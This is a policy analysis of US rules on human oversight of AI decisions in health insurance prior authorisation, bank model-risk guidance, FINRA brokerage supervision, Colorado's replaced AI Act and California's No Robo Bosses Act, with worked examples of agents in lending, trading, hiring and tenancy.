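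The federal rule requires a professional to review a denial that the plan proposes to issue, and software may generate that proposal, while California's SB 1120 requires the clinician to make the determination. A court might treat the two as equivalent, but a plan whose doctors check denials drafted by software more clearly fits the federal wording. SB 1120 would probably not have helped Lokken even if he had lived in California, because he had a Medicare Advantage plan.

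Traditional Medicare, which the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs directly, has largely operated without prior authorisation. On 1 January 2026 CMS began a pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies under contract to CMS use AI to review requests for selected procedures and issue initial decisions, but a licensed clinician must sign off before any formal refusal, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*.

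The clinician therefore reviews a case after the software has assessed it. The digital-rights group EFF, which has sued for records, says little is known about the contractors' systems, so it is hard to judge how independent the clinician's review is. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that a doctor who receives an unfavourable prior authorisation decision can appeal only after performing the procedure and submitting a claim. A doctor who won't risk working unpaid therefore cannot appeal, and the patient depends heavily on the clinician who signed the decision.

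Early reports on the pilot are unfavourable. *Early WISeR Model Data Shows Rising Delays in Medicare Prior Authorization* (BHM Healthcare Solutions) says that hospital data presented to Congress showed patients waiting longer for care. In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous" and full of red tape, while federal officials said that prior authorisation can reduce fraud and contain costs. The requirement for a human signature doesn't help patients who are still waiting for a decision, because it applies only to refusals.

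A finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, has exposed the pilot to possible repeal, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. A bill introduced in December 2025 would ban the pilot.

### How other states have worded the rule

Four states passed laws against AI denials in 2025, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Arizona's HB 2175 requires a health care provider to review a claim or prior authorisation request independently before the insurer denies it. Requiring independent review addresses the problem in the Cigna and UnitedHealth cases better than requiring a signature would, because a doctor who adopts the software's answer has not reviewed the request independently.

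Nebraska's statute is weaker. It prohibits reviewers from basing coverage decisions "solely" on an AI-based algorithm, according to Mondaq, and "solely" has the same weakness here as in Article 22 of the GDPR. Alabama's SB 63, in effect since 1 October 2026, also prohibits decisions made solely by AI, but under it insurers must also disclose when they use AI in a review, and decisions should reflect the patient's own clinical circumstances.

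Alabama's law is one of seven state laws on AI in health insurance passed in 2026, according to *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (Becker's, 2026). States added these oversight duties for health insurers while the EU was postponing its own for high-risk systems, and despite federal efforts to override state AI laws. The Doctors Not AI Act, proposed in Congress, would go further than most of the state laws. It would prohibit insurers from presuming that an AI system's output is valid and require a licensed professional to evaluate the patient independently, according to Skeete's *Doctors Not AI Act of 2026*.

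Under new laws, Washington State will require annual reporting on denials that involved AI, and Utah will require published statistics and independent medical judgment, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws*. Most of the 2026 laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Washington's reports should help show how often software contributes to a denial, but regulators will still need timestamps and case files to tell whether the clinician read anything before signing.

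## Human supervision rules for AI in American banks and brokerages

American financial regulation mostly lets firms decide how to make their decisions and supervises how they check their own work, whereas health insurance rules specify which professional must make a decision. Regulators have long expected banks to check their mathematical models and required brokerages to supervise their staff. A general-purpose agent runs on a model and does the work of an employee, so it resembles both. In April 2026 the federal banking regulators left agents out of their guidance on models, but brokerages' duty to supervise still applies whatever technology they use.

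### How banks check their models

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, to value investments and to estimate how much capital they need. For fifteen years the main guide to checking these models was the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7. It was issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. A third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted the guidance in 2017.

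SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could include expert judgement, but the output had to be a number. A bank could cause harm by using a model that was wrong, or by using a sound model for something it was not designed to do.

Developers were supposed to state a model's purpose clearly at the start and test the model under extreme conditions. People with some independence from its developers and users then validated it by examining its design and comparing its estimates with what later happened. Monitoring continued after launch because a credit-scoring model built during a boom may underestimate defaults in a recession.

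The guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. According to the Federal Reserve and OCC, this depends on incentives, competence and influence. They warned that a model's users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. Other oversight rules rarely mention incentives; Article 26 of the EU AI Act, for example, does not.

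SR 11-7 did not require a person to approve each decision, so a bank could let a validated model approve thousands of loans automatically. People checked the model itself, as they do under Article 14, but the bank that used the model was responsible for those checks even if another company had built it.

### The 2026 replacement and its exclusion of agents

The three regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps validation, monitoring and effective challenge but gives banks more freedom in how they do them. For example, a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it, if it watches the model more closely until then. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, but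 they may still act against legal violations or unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

In a footnote, the regulators say that generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI are "not within the scope of this guidance". The only reason they give is that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They say a bank's own risk-management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for any tool outside the guidance. Other kinds of AI, such as a conventional machine-learning model that predicts defaults, remain in scope.

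The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, would come "in the near future". In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, still described the request as planned.

The exclusion depends on the technology, which makes it unusual among the rules that affect agents. Consider a bank that uses a statistical model to estimate an applicant's chance of default. An agent reads the loan application, runs the model, looks through the applicant's bank statements and recommends a decision. The statistical model is in scope, but the agent, which can misread or disregard its estimate, is not. If the bank scrapped the statistical model and asked the agent for a probability, the guidance would no longer cover the estimate at all. (Laws that apply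 to lending decisions, such as Colorado's, would not make this distinction.)

The exclusion changed little for some agents. An agent that only drafts letters produces no quantitative estimate, so it probably wouldn't have met the 2011 definition of a model either. But in 2011 the regulators also said that qualitative approaches outside the definition should go through "a rigorous control process". The 2026 footnote leaves the bank to decide how rigorous its controls should be.

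### The OCC's framework for examiners

In November 2026 the OCC partly addressed the omission with a framework for its bank examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). A recent executive order uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence, so the framework also covers ordinary software, though it applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. The OCC (2026) wrote it with the help of AI and says that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

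The OCC suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, the authority the bank gives it and the degree of human oversight, with less weight on technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps to draft internal documents. This is a better test than the one in April's footnote, because a payment to the wrong account does the customer the same harm whatever kind of software sent it.

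The OCC's framework describes both a human in the loop, who approves an output or action beforehand, and a human on the loop, who monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene (Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The choice between them may depend on the possible consequences, the agent's autonomy, the volume of work and whether the action is reversible.

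Before deploying an agent, a bank may also document what the agent is and is not for, which data it can access, which actions it can take, and when a human must review its work. This would give a general-purpose agent a defined purpose inside the bank, however broadly its provider advertises it. Under the EU AI Act, the provider's description of that purpose is usually the one that counts, but the bank is much better placed to know how its staff will use the agent.

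But the word "may" is important because, as Morrison Foerster points out, the framework creates no enforceable requirements and sets no supervisory expectations for banks. A bank that puts no human in or on the loop does not breach the framework, though its examiner can now draw on it for difficult questions.

### The brokerages' duty to supervise

Brokerages have a binding duty to supervise the people who work for them. It comes from Rule 3110 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a not-for-profit body that writes and enforces rules for brokerages under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The rule requires each firm to have a supervisory system and written procedures reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's own rules. The firm must designate registered principals, supervisors who have qualified for the role, to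 carry out this supervision.

FINRA intends its rules to be technologically neutral, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2025 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), so they still apply when a firm uses generative AI. If a firm uses AI to supervise, its procedures may need to address whether the model is reliable and accurate. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) infers from FINRA's latest oversight report that the regulator expects at least some human oversight "and/or" modified quality-control testing. On that reading, a firm might satisfy FINRA with good testing and no human check of individual outputs.

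In that report, published in December 2025, FINRA lists agents "acting autonomously without human validation and approval" first among the risks they pose. It also warns that agents may exceed the authority a user meant to give them, that long chains of reasoning may be hard to trace afterwards, and that general-purpose agents may lack the knowledge needed for complex, industry-specific tasks.

FINRA does not prohibit agents from acting without approval. FINRA's *GenAI*, the report's chapter on AI, says firms may wish to consider where to put a human in the loop and how to track and restrict an agent's actions. But autonomy is part of what FINRA means by an agent. Ruppert, writing as a FINRA executive in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, defines agents as systems that complete tasks "without human intervention". FINRA's *Agentic AI Graphic* (2026) includes agents that devise trading strategies and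 execute them with "varying levels of human oversight".

### An agent that writes to clients and trades

A stockbroker with 200 clients gives an AI office agent access to their accounts. She asks it to find every client whose investments have drifted from the agreed mix, write to them, and place the trades needed to restore that mix. The agent finds 140 such clients.

FINRA Rule 3110 covers the supervision of people, and an AI agent can't register as a broker or take the qualifying exam. The principal who supervises a stockbroker must therefore supervise what the stockbroker does through the agent. The firm remains responsible, even if the provider never intended the agent for trading.

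The checks on the letters depend on who receives them. Plyler (2025), in *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI*, notes that AI output can count as correspondence, a retail communication or an institutional communication. Under FINRA's Rule 2210, a written message to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a retail communication, and one to 25 or fewer is correspondence. The checks on trades depend mainly on whether the client chose the trade or gave the firm discretion to choose it.

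| What the agent does | Before it takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the same letter to 140 retail clients | A principal must generally approve the letter | The firm keeps a record |
| Writes a different letter to one client | No approval required | A principal may review letters by sample, based on risk |
| Places a trade the client has approved | Automated limits on the order, if the firm has direct market access | A principal may review trades by sample, based on risk |
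| Chooses and places a trade itself | The client's written authorisation, the firm's acceptance of the account and any automated limits | A principal must promptly approve each order in writing |

An agent can weaken the first of these checks without anyone intending it. Writing 140 different letters used to take weeks, so a stockbroker would send a standard letter, and a principal would read it first. The agent can write 140 individual letters in minutes. If they differ in substance, each is correspondence, and the firm may send them all before a principal reads any. (Changing only the names and figures probably wouldn't be enough.)

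A sample may then miss a serious mistake. If the agent gives four of the 140 clients wrong advice and the principal reads seven letters at random, she has about a 19% chance of finding at least one of the four. A firm could improve those odds by using software to flag letters that recommend a sale or promise a return, and reading every flagged letter.

When the agent chooses the trades, FINRA's Rule 3260 on discretionary accounts applies. The client's written authorisation must name an individual, and an agent is not an individual. The firm would probably have to name the stockbroker, but it is unclear whether she is exercising her discretion if she lets the agent choose. The rule also requires prompt approval of each order, which is stricter than reviewing only a sample, although the approval can come after the trade.

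The automated limits come from the SEC's market access rule. A firm with direct access to an exchange must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that appear to be errors. Software checks every order before it reaches the market, while people set the limits and review how well they work. Nannini and colleagues similarly advise enforcing an agent's limits outside the language model. The rule's checks would stop an order for a million shares that should have been for a thousand, but not a normal-sized sale at a normal price from the wrong client's account.

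### Relief from a poor fit, or a gap

Supporters of the banking exclusion can reasonably argue that SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance, suited agents badly. The law firm Davis Polk says many people considered it overly prescriptive yet unclear in important areas. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) adds that, according to industry feedback and the OCC, the guidance was more prescriptive in practice than regulators had intended, especially for community banks. Validation also works best on a stable model with a measurable output, but an agent may answer the same request differently on two days, and its provider may replace the underlying model after the bank has tested it.

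These arguments support rewriting the guidance more than they support leaving agents out of it. The new version lets each bank adapt its checks to the risk of any model it covers, so it is hardly too rigid for agents. Effective challenge doesn't depend on a particular technology either. The pace of change is a better argument for leaving agents out. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) reports that regulators consider definitive guidance impractical while the technology moves so fast, but maintains that banks must still address its risks.

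American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers must sort out many concerns about AI for themselves, especially those about agents. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell emphasises that general expectations for risk management still apply to these tools. Both are right. A regulator can act against a bank whose agent creates unsafe conditions, but those expectations do not specify who should challenge an agent or how independent that person should be.

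SR 26-2 would not have forced banks to supervise agents even if the regulators had included them, since a bank can't be criticized solely for ignoring the guidance. But because the regulators excluded agents, banks lost a shared standard that an employee could cite when arguing against a launch. The loss matters most for agents that estimate risk or move money, and much less for those that draft internal memos.

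In June, PYMNTS reported in *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) that bank examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some tools to make sure these systems operate safely. By October, regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

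Federal regulators have recently made it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of a bank. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to scrap those policies because they could obstruct the oversight of AI-related risks. If the policies stay, the general powers that are supposed to cover agents will be weaker in practice than they are in law.

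State regulators have moved in the other direction. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, so the playbook could reach many that are too small for SR 26-2 to be very relevant. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that a group of attorneys general also wants Congress to reverse the federal agencies' approach of leaving agents outside their guidance.

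## Colorado's AI law, repealed and replaced before it took effect

Colorado's 2024 Act covered automated decisions in hiring, lending, housing and several other fields, whereas the health insurance and brokerage rules each cover one industry. It would have required companies to manage the risks of their AI systems in advance and let people appeal decisions to a human. The legislature replaced the Act in May 2026, less than seven weeks before these duties were to take effect.

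### The 2024 Act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) classified an AI system as high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. The EU AI Act uses the same term but bases it on the provider's intended purpose. Colorado's test depended mainly on what the system did in use, so an agent sold for general use would have become high-risk once an employer used it to reject job applicants.

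Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. Developers also had to document how they had tested a system, what its limitations were and how an individual should monitor it. If a developer learned that its system had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

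Deployers had to have a risk-management programme and complete an impact assessment at least once a year. The assessment had to describe the deployer's process for overseeing the system, so part of the oversight duty applied before anyone complained. Deployers with fewer than fifty employees were exempt from these requirements under certain conditions.

When a decision went against someone, the Act required the deployer to give the main reasons, let the person correct wrong data and offer an appeal. The appeal had to allow human review "if technically feasible", unless an appeal was against the person's interests, for example because delay might endanger their life. But the Act did not define human review, so a company could have argued that it was enough for a clerk to glance at the score and confirm it.

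### The lawsuit and the repeal

The duties were due to start on 1 February 2026. A bill passed in 2025 moved the date to 30 June 2026, according to Braidwood (2026), who runs the vendor GLACIS. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that legislators had been trying to revise the Act since its signing. Phil Weiser, the attorney general who would have enforced it, was also sceptical of it.

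On 9 April 2026 xAI, the developer of the language model Grok, sued Weiser in federal court (Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*). xAI argued that the Act unconstitutionally regulated commerce outside Colorado (JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*). It also argued that key provisions were too vague and that the Act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection (Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

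The federal government moved to join the case on 24 April, four months after an executive order set up a task force to litigate over state AI laws. The judge allowed it to join the same day, according to Rocky Mountain Voice, a local news outlet. The Justice Department objected that the Act required companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Its complaint relied entirely on equal protection, so it targeted the anti-discrimination duties, not the right to a human appeal.

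Legislators introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, a week later. It passed both chambers by 9 May, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May (FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026)). The lawsuit probably added urgency, but the legislature also had to finish before its session ended on 13 May, and the revision had been under discussion for two years.

The new Act has no duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and no exemption for diversity efforts, but companies can still be liable under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws for decisions that software influenced. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that a Trump administration proposal on state AI laws in July still singled out the Colorado law for criticism, despite the repeal.

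### What the replacement kept

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Mainly AI that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one | Software whose output materially influences a consequential decision |
| Developers | Reasonable care, documentation, a public statement and reports of discrimination | Documentation, instructions and notice of updates, only for uses they marketed or agreed to |
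| Deployers | Reasonable care, a risk-management programme, impact assessments, notices and reasons | Notice beforehand, an explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome, and records for three years |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible; no definition | On request, to the extent commercially reasonable; detailed definition |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, often after 60 days to fix the violation |

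The replacement law kept the right to review but dropped most of the design and governance duties. Cost may be part of the reason, because a company pays for a review only when someone asks for one, but pays for a risk programme every year. The programmes and assessments also existed largely to prevent algorithmic discrimination, so they lost much of their purpose when legislators dropped the duty to prevent it. One state's experience with a right that nobody has yet used is weak evidence that review rights are easier to defend in general.

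The right to human review also changed. The old law required review where "technically feasible", which would rarely have excused a company, because a person can nearly always read a file. The new law requires it where "commercially reasonable", so a company can argue that review costs too much. But the new definition of review makes a token review much harder to defend.

### Influence and review

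Under the Colorado General Assembly's new text, software materially influences a decision if its output is more than a minor factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

This test covers far more decisions than Article 22 of the GDPR, which does not apply when a person takes a meaningful part in the decision. In Colorado, a manager who considers an agent's score and then decides for herself may still have made a covered decision if the score affected the result.

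It is hard to prove what affected a manager's decision, so the attorney general has proposed presuming, under certain conditions, that a system's output influenced it. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (Crenshaw, 2026), describes the 6 October version, in which the presumption applies when the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the outcome was consistent with it. A company can rebut the presumption by showing that it consistently applied a fixed cut-off or that someone independently reviewed substantial information, or by producing other evidence from the time.

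Crenshaw objects that the presumption penalises accurate tools, because it would apply even when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same answer as the tool. The logic is sound, but the employer could rebut the presumption in that case, and it holds the records of how it decided, which the applicant doesn't have. The Act expressly allows the attorney general to adopt presumptions on this point.

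Meaningful human review requires a reviewer who has authority over the decision and looks at the primary evidence. The reviewer must also have training and enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it. In hiring, the primary evidence would presumably include the CV itself, so reading only the agent's summary would be risky.

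The attorney general's August draft added that the reviewer must be independent and work without the tool's help, according to the law firm Seyfarth. That would stop an employer from having an agent prepare the review of its own decision. Crenshaw calls the October version of the review rule too prescriptive and says that the Act requires only a trained reviewer who can override the decision. But the Act also requires that the reviewer consider primary evidence, not default to the system's output, and have access to enough information to understand that output.

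The legislature left "commercially reasonable" undefined. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) explains that the rules will list factors for deciding when the term applies. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports that the August draft presumed that review was due for severe and irreversible denials of basic needs.

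SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, wants companies to be able to refuse review of some high-volume decisions, such as job and credit card applications. Higher volume does raise the cost of review, but companies automate decisions mainly when they have many to make, so this exception would remove the right to review from many of the people who need it most.

### Who is exempt

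Hospitals, health plans and others covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, are largely exempt unless the decision concerns employment. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate rules on algorithms in insurance count as complying with the Act, except as employers. The Act also excludes medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees. Schools and universities can use their existing procedures for student records and appeals. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) considers such accommodations absent or underdeveloped in the 2024 Act.

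The replacement drops a provision that treated a bank as compliant with the 2024 Act if its regulators examined it under AI guidance at least as strict as that Act. Lenders may use their federal notices to meet the replacement's disclosure duties if those notices contain what Colorado requires, but they must still offer human review. So a Colorado lender whose AI agent recommends refusing a loan apparently must offer the applicant human review, even though federal guidance on bank models does not cover agents. The replacement does not apply to decisions made through fraud-prevention and anti-money-laundering controls.

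### How the Act treats general-purpose tools

A developer's duties depend on what it sold the product for, and a deployer's on what it used the product for. The developer must provide documentation only if it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the product to influence consequential decisions. Its liability for discrimination has similar limits. An employer that uses a tool for something the developer never intended remains responsible for the decision.

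If the provider of the office agent never mentions hiring or housing, its customer will probably carry all the duties under Colorado's law. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, not mentioning them would have nearly the opposite effect. A provider therefore has less reason to exclude hiring in Colorado, and more reason to avoid advertising it. If its website showed the agent shortlisting candidates, the provider would have trouble denying that it marketed the product for that use.

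The Act also excludes some chat tools altogether. The exclusion covers technology that communicates with consumers to answer questions, make recommendations or generate content, on two conditions:

- no "person" has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended it for use in a consequential decision;
- an acceptable use policy prohibits using its content in one.

The 2024 Act had a similar exclusion, but it ended as soon as the tool became a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The new wording is less clear because it depends on who counts as a "person". If the word means only the seller, an employer could ignore the usage policy, reject applicants with a chat tool and have no duties to them under the law. If it includes the employer, the exclusion ends when the manager decides to use the tool for hiring. The second reading fits the text better, since nothing limits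 "person" to sellers and the customer often configures the agent. An agent that ranks people and sends letters also does more than communicate with consumers.

Another exclusion, which may matter more in daily use, covers software that only summarises or organises information for a person, as long as it produces no score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. An employer could therefore ask the agent for eighty summaries and no scores. The manager would then have to choose for herself, which is an improvement. But a summary that omits an applicant's main qualification can get the applicant rejected just as a low score would, and the applicant would have no right to a review.

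The split between developers and deployers may also leave an employer unable to offer the review that the Act defines. A reviewer must be able to understand the main factors behind an output, but the provider of an agent not marketed for hiring has no duty to explain them. The employer can ask the agent why it scored someone poorly, but the answer may not describe what produced the score. If the employer could not offer a proper review, it would have to argue that one was not commercially reasonable.

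The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) partly addresses this for products built on another company's model. In its example, a company that sells such a product must obtain the upstream developers' documentation "to the extent possible", and must pass it on if it markets the product for consequential decisions. A start-up selling a hiring agent would therefore have to pass on the documentation, but one selling a general-purpose agent might not.

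### A rejected applicant and a rejected tenant

Suppose a Colorado employer uses an agent to rank eighty applicants and draft rejections for the bottom sixty, and a manager sends them. The Act applies even if the manager read every draft, because employment is a covered field and the ranking affected the outcome.

The employer must have given notice beforehand, and can do so with a prominent statement on its recruitment page. Within 30 days of the decision, it must explain to each of the sixty what part the agent played and how to ask for a review. If the score was a main reason for the rejection, the August draft would require the employer to disclose it. The applicant has the right to correct wrong facts, such as a missing qualification, but not the score itself.

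If six of the sixty asked for a review, someone could reread their applications in 18 minutes, at three minutes each. An employer would struggle to call that commercially unreasonable. But the Act does not require the employer to keep the job open during the review, so an applicant might win the review and find the position filled.

SIFMA has asked for a change to the rules, arguing that software which sorts applications for human review should not count as influencing the human's decision. That argument holds for the twenty applications that the manager reads closely. But the sorting effectively decided the other sixty, and SIFMA's change could take away those applicants' right to a review.

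Suppose a landlord's AI agent reads an application for a flat, checks the applicant's income and recommends refusal, and the landlord follows the recommendation. Colorado's Act covers residential leases, so the applicant may ask for a review. Housing is not one of the eight areas in Annex III of the EU AI Act, although a creditworthiness check on a tenant might fall under essential services. Colorado's Act can also apply when a tenant is accepted on worse terms. In one of the August draft's examples, a tenant with a score of 82 out of 100 for the risk of property damage has to pay a larger deposit. The landlord must disclose the score and the data behind it.

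Losing a home is serious enough that the August draft's presumption in favour of review might apply. The bigger problem is that the explanation can arrive up to 30 days after the refusal, and another tenant may have moved in by then. Requiring approval before the refusal letter went out would help more, but the Act doesn't do so.

### A narrower law, or a weaker one

Most of the 2024 Act's duties already applied only to systems that made or shaped consequential decisions, so PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) overstates the change when it credits the revised law with shifting attention from the technology to its real-world outcomes. A better argument for the replacement is that companies can comply with it more easily, and that its remaining duties still affect many of them. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points out that the replacement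 applies to organisations of every size, including nonprofits, while California's new rules on automated decisions exempt businesses below certain thresholds.

In October, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in calling for stronger rules. The groups consider the proposed rules a positive step, but EPIC's counsel Kara Williams testified that many of them would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". The Act's broad exemptions support this concern. For example, a patient whose health plan uses an agent has no right to review, however serious the decision.

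Another weakness is that individuals cannot sue under this law, though they could not under the 2024 Act either. An employer that ignores a request for review faces action under this law only if the attorney general takes up the case. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. People can still sue under other laws, including those against discrimination. In discrimination cases, a contract generally cannot make a deployer pay for a developer's violations, or the reverse.

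### The rules and the stay on enforcement

The attorney general must adopt rules on disclosure and review by 1 January 2027, the day the Act takes effect. The office filed its first draft on 11 August and planned a revision by 23 September, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The revision came out on 6 October, and a public hearing followed on 26 October. As of early December the office does not appear to have published final rules.

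Business groups asked for more time at the hearing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, had warned in September that companies might have two months or less to prepare once the rules were settled, which it said was too short to train reviewers and give them access to the evidence. The complaint is reasonable for the detailed rules, but the Act's definition of meaningful human review has been public since May.

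The attorney general kept the January date and said the office would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies came into compliance. Crenshaw replied that such a statement doesn't bind the office and asked for at least twelve months after publication or a formal grace period.

Enforcement has been suspended since xAI's lawsuit, and the case was continuing in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). The suspension matters because the 2024 duties were due on 30 June 2026, but the replacement, which also repeals the old text, takes effect only on 1 January 2027. On a literal reading, the old duties could have applied for the six months in between. Lawyers nonetheless treat them as never having taken effect, and Zweifel-Keegan calls the 2024 law "never implemented".

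xAI's lawsuit could still delay the new Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). But xAI challenged the old law, and the anti-discrimination duties it objected to are gone. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the compliance deadline.

From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year on how many enforcement actions the office has brought and how many companies it has given time to fix a violation. The Act does not require figures on how many people asked for a human review, how many companies refused, or how often a reviewer changed the decision. The reporting duty expires on 1 January 2030, after two reports.

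## California's rules on automated decisions about workers and consumers

California's newest workplace law, Senate Bill 947 (the No Robo Bosses Act), starts on 1 July 2027. It applies only when an employer disciplines or dismisses a worker, and it requires a human check before the decision, even if the worker doesn't request one. Colorado gives people a human review only after a decision, and only if they ask. Separate regulations from California's privacy agency cover many more decisions, including hiring, pay, loans and housing, but a business can avoid them by giving a person a real part in the decision.

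### The bill that Newsom vetoed

State Senator Jerry McNerney's first attempt was Senate Bill 7. He argued that hundreds of "bossware" products were on the market and that some had caused errors such as accidental terminations, according to the trade publication HR Dive. Both chambers passed the bill in September 2025.

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), an employer could not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline, dismiss or deactivate a worker (deactivation usually means closing a gig worker's account). An employer that relied primarily on such a system for one of these decisions had to have a human reviewer examine the output and compile any other relevant information.

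But much of the bill concerned notice. Employers had to tell affected workers at least 30 days before first using a system for decisions about matters such as pay, schedules, promotion or tasks. They also had to keep an updated list of all their systems and tell job applicants if software would be used in hiring. They could not use customer ratings as the only or main input for any employment decision.

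Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. In his message, printed in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply to "even the most innocuous tools". He also thought the limit on customer ratings would take away a useful way to reward good employees. He wanted to see how well the privacy agency's forthcoming regulations worked before adding a law.

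Newsom's complaint about notices was reasonable. The bill covered any software whose score or recommendation helped someone make a decision with a material effect on people, so an employer using an ordinary scheduling program could have had to notify every employee on the rota. His wish to wait for the privacy regulations is harder to reconcile with his signing of SB 947 in September 2026. The regulations' duties on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims in *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making, Risk Assessments*, so nobody could have assessed them in practice when he signed the bill.

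He said he shared McNerney's concern about dismissals and did not object to human review of them, which gave McNerney a fairly clear idea of what to cut.

### What changed in the second version

| | SB 7 (vetoed in 2025) | SB 947 (signed in 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Notice before use | To workers and job applicants | None |
| Customer ratings | Not as the only or main input | No limit |
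| The human's task | Review the output and other relevant information | Corroborate the decision |
| If the output doesn't hold up | No rule | The employer may not use it |
| The worker's own data | A copy covering 12 months | A description |
| Labor Commissioner | Must enforce | May enforce |

The signed law is narrower than SB 7, but its rule on human review is stricter in one respect. Under SB 7, an employer could still have acted on an output that a reviewer had found unreliable.

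When Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill, it required "independent verification" and would have banned systems that use workers' personal information to predict what they will do, according to his office's *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*. An analysis for the California Legislature describes a version that required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation". Legislators later replaced this with corroboration and removed workers' right to sue. They also narrowed the ban on prediction to cases in which an employer predicts that workers will exercise their legal rights and acts against them for it, so an employer may still use software to predict who is likely to resign.

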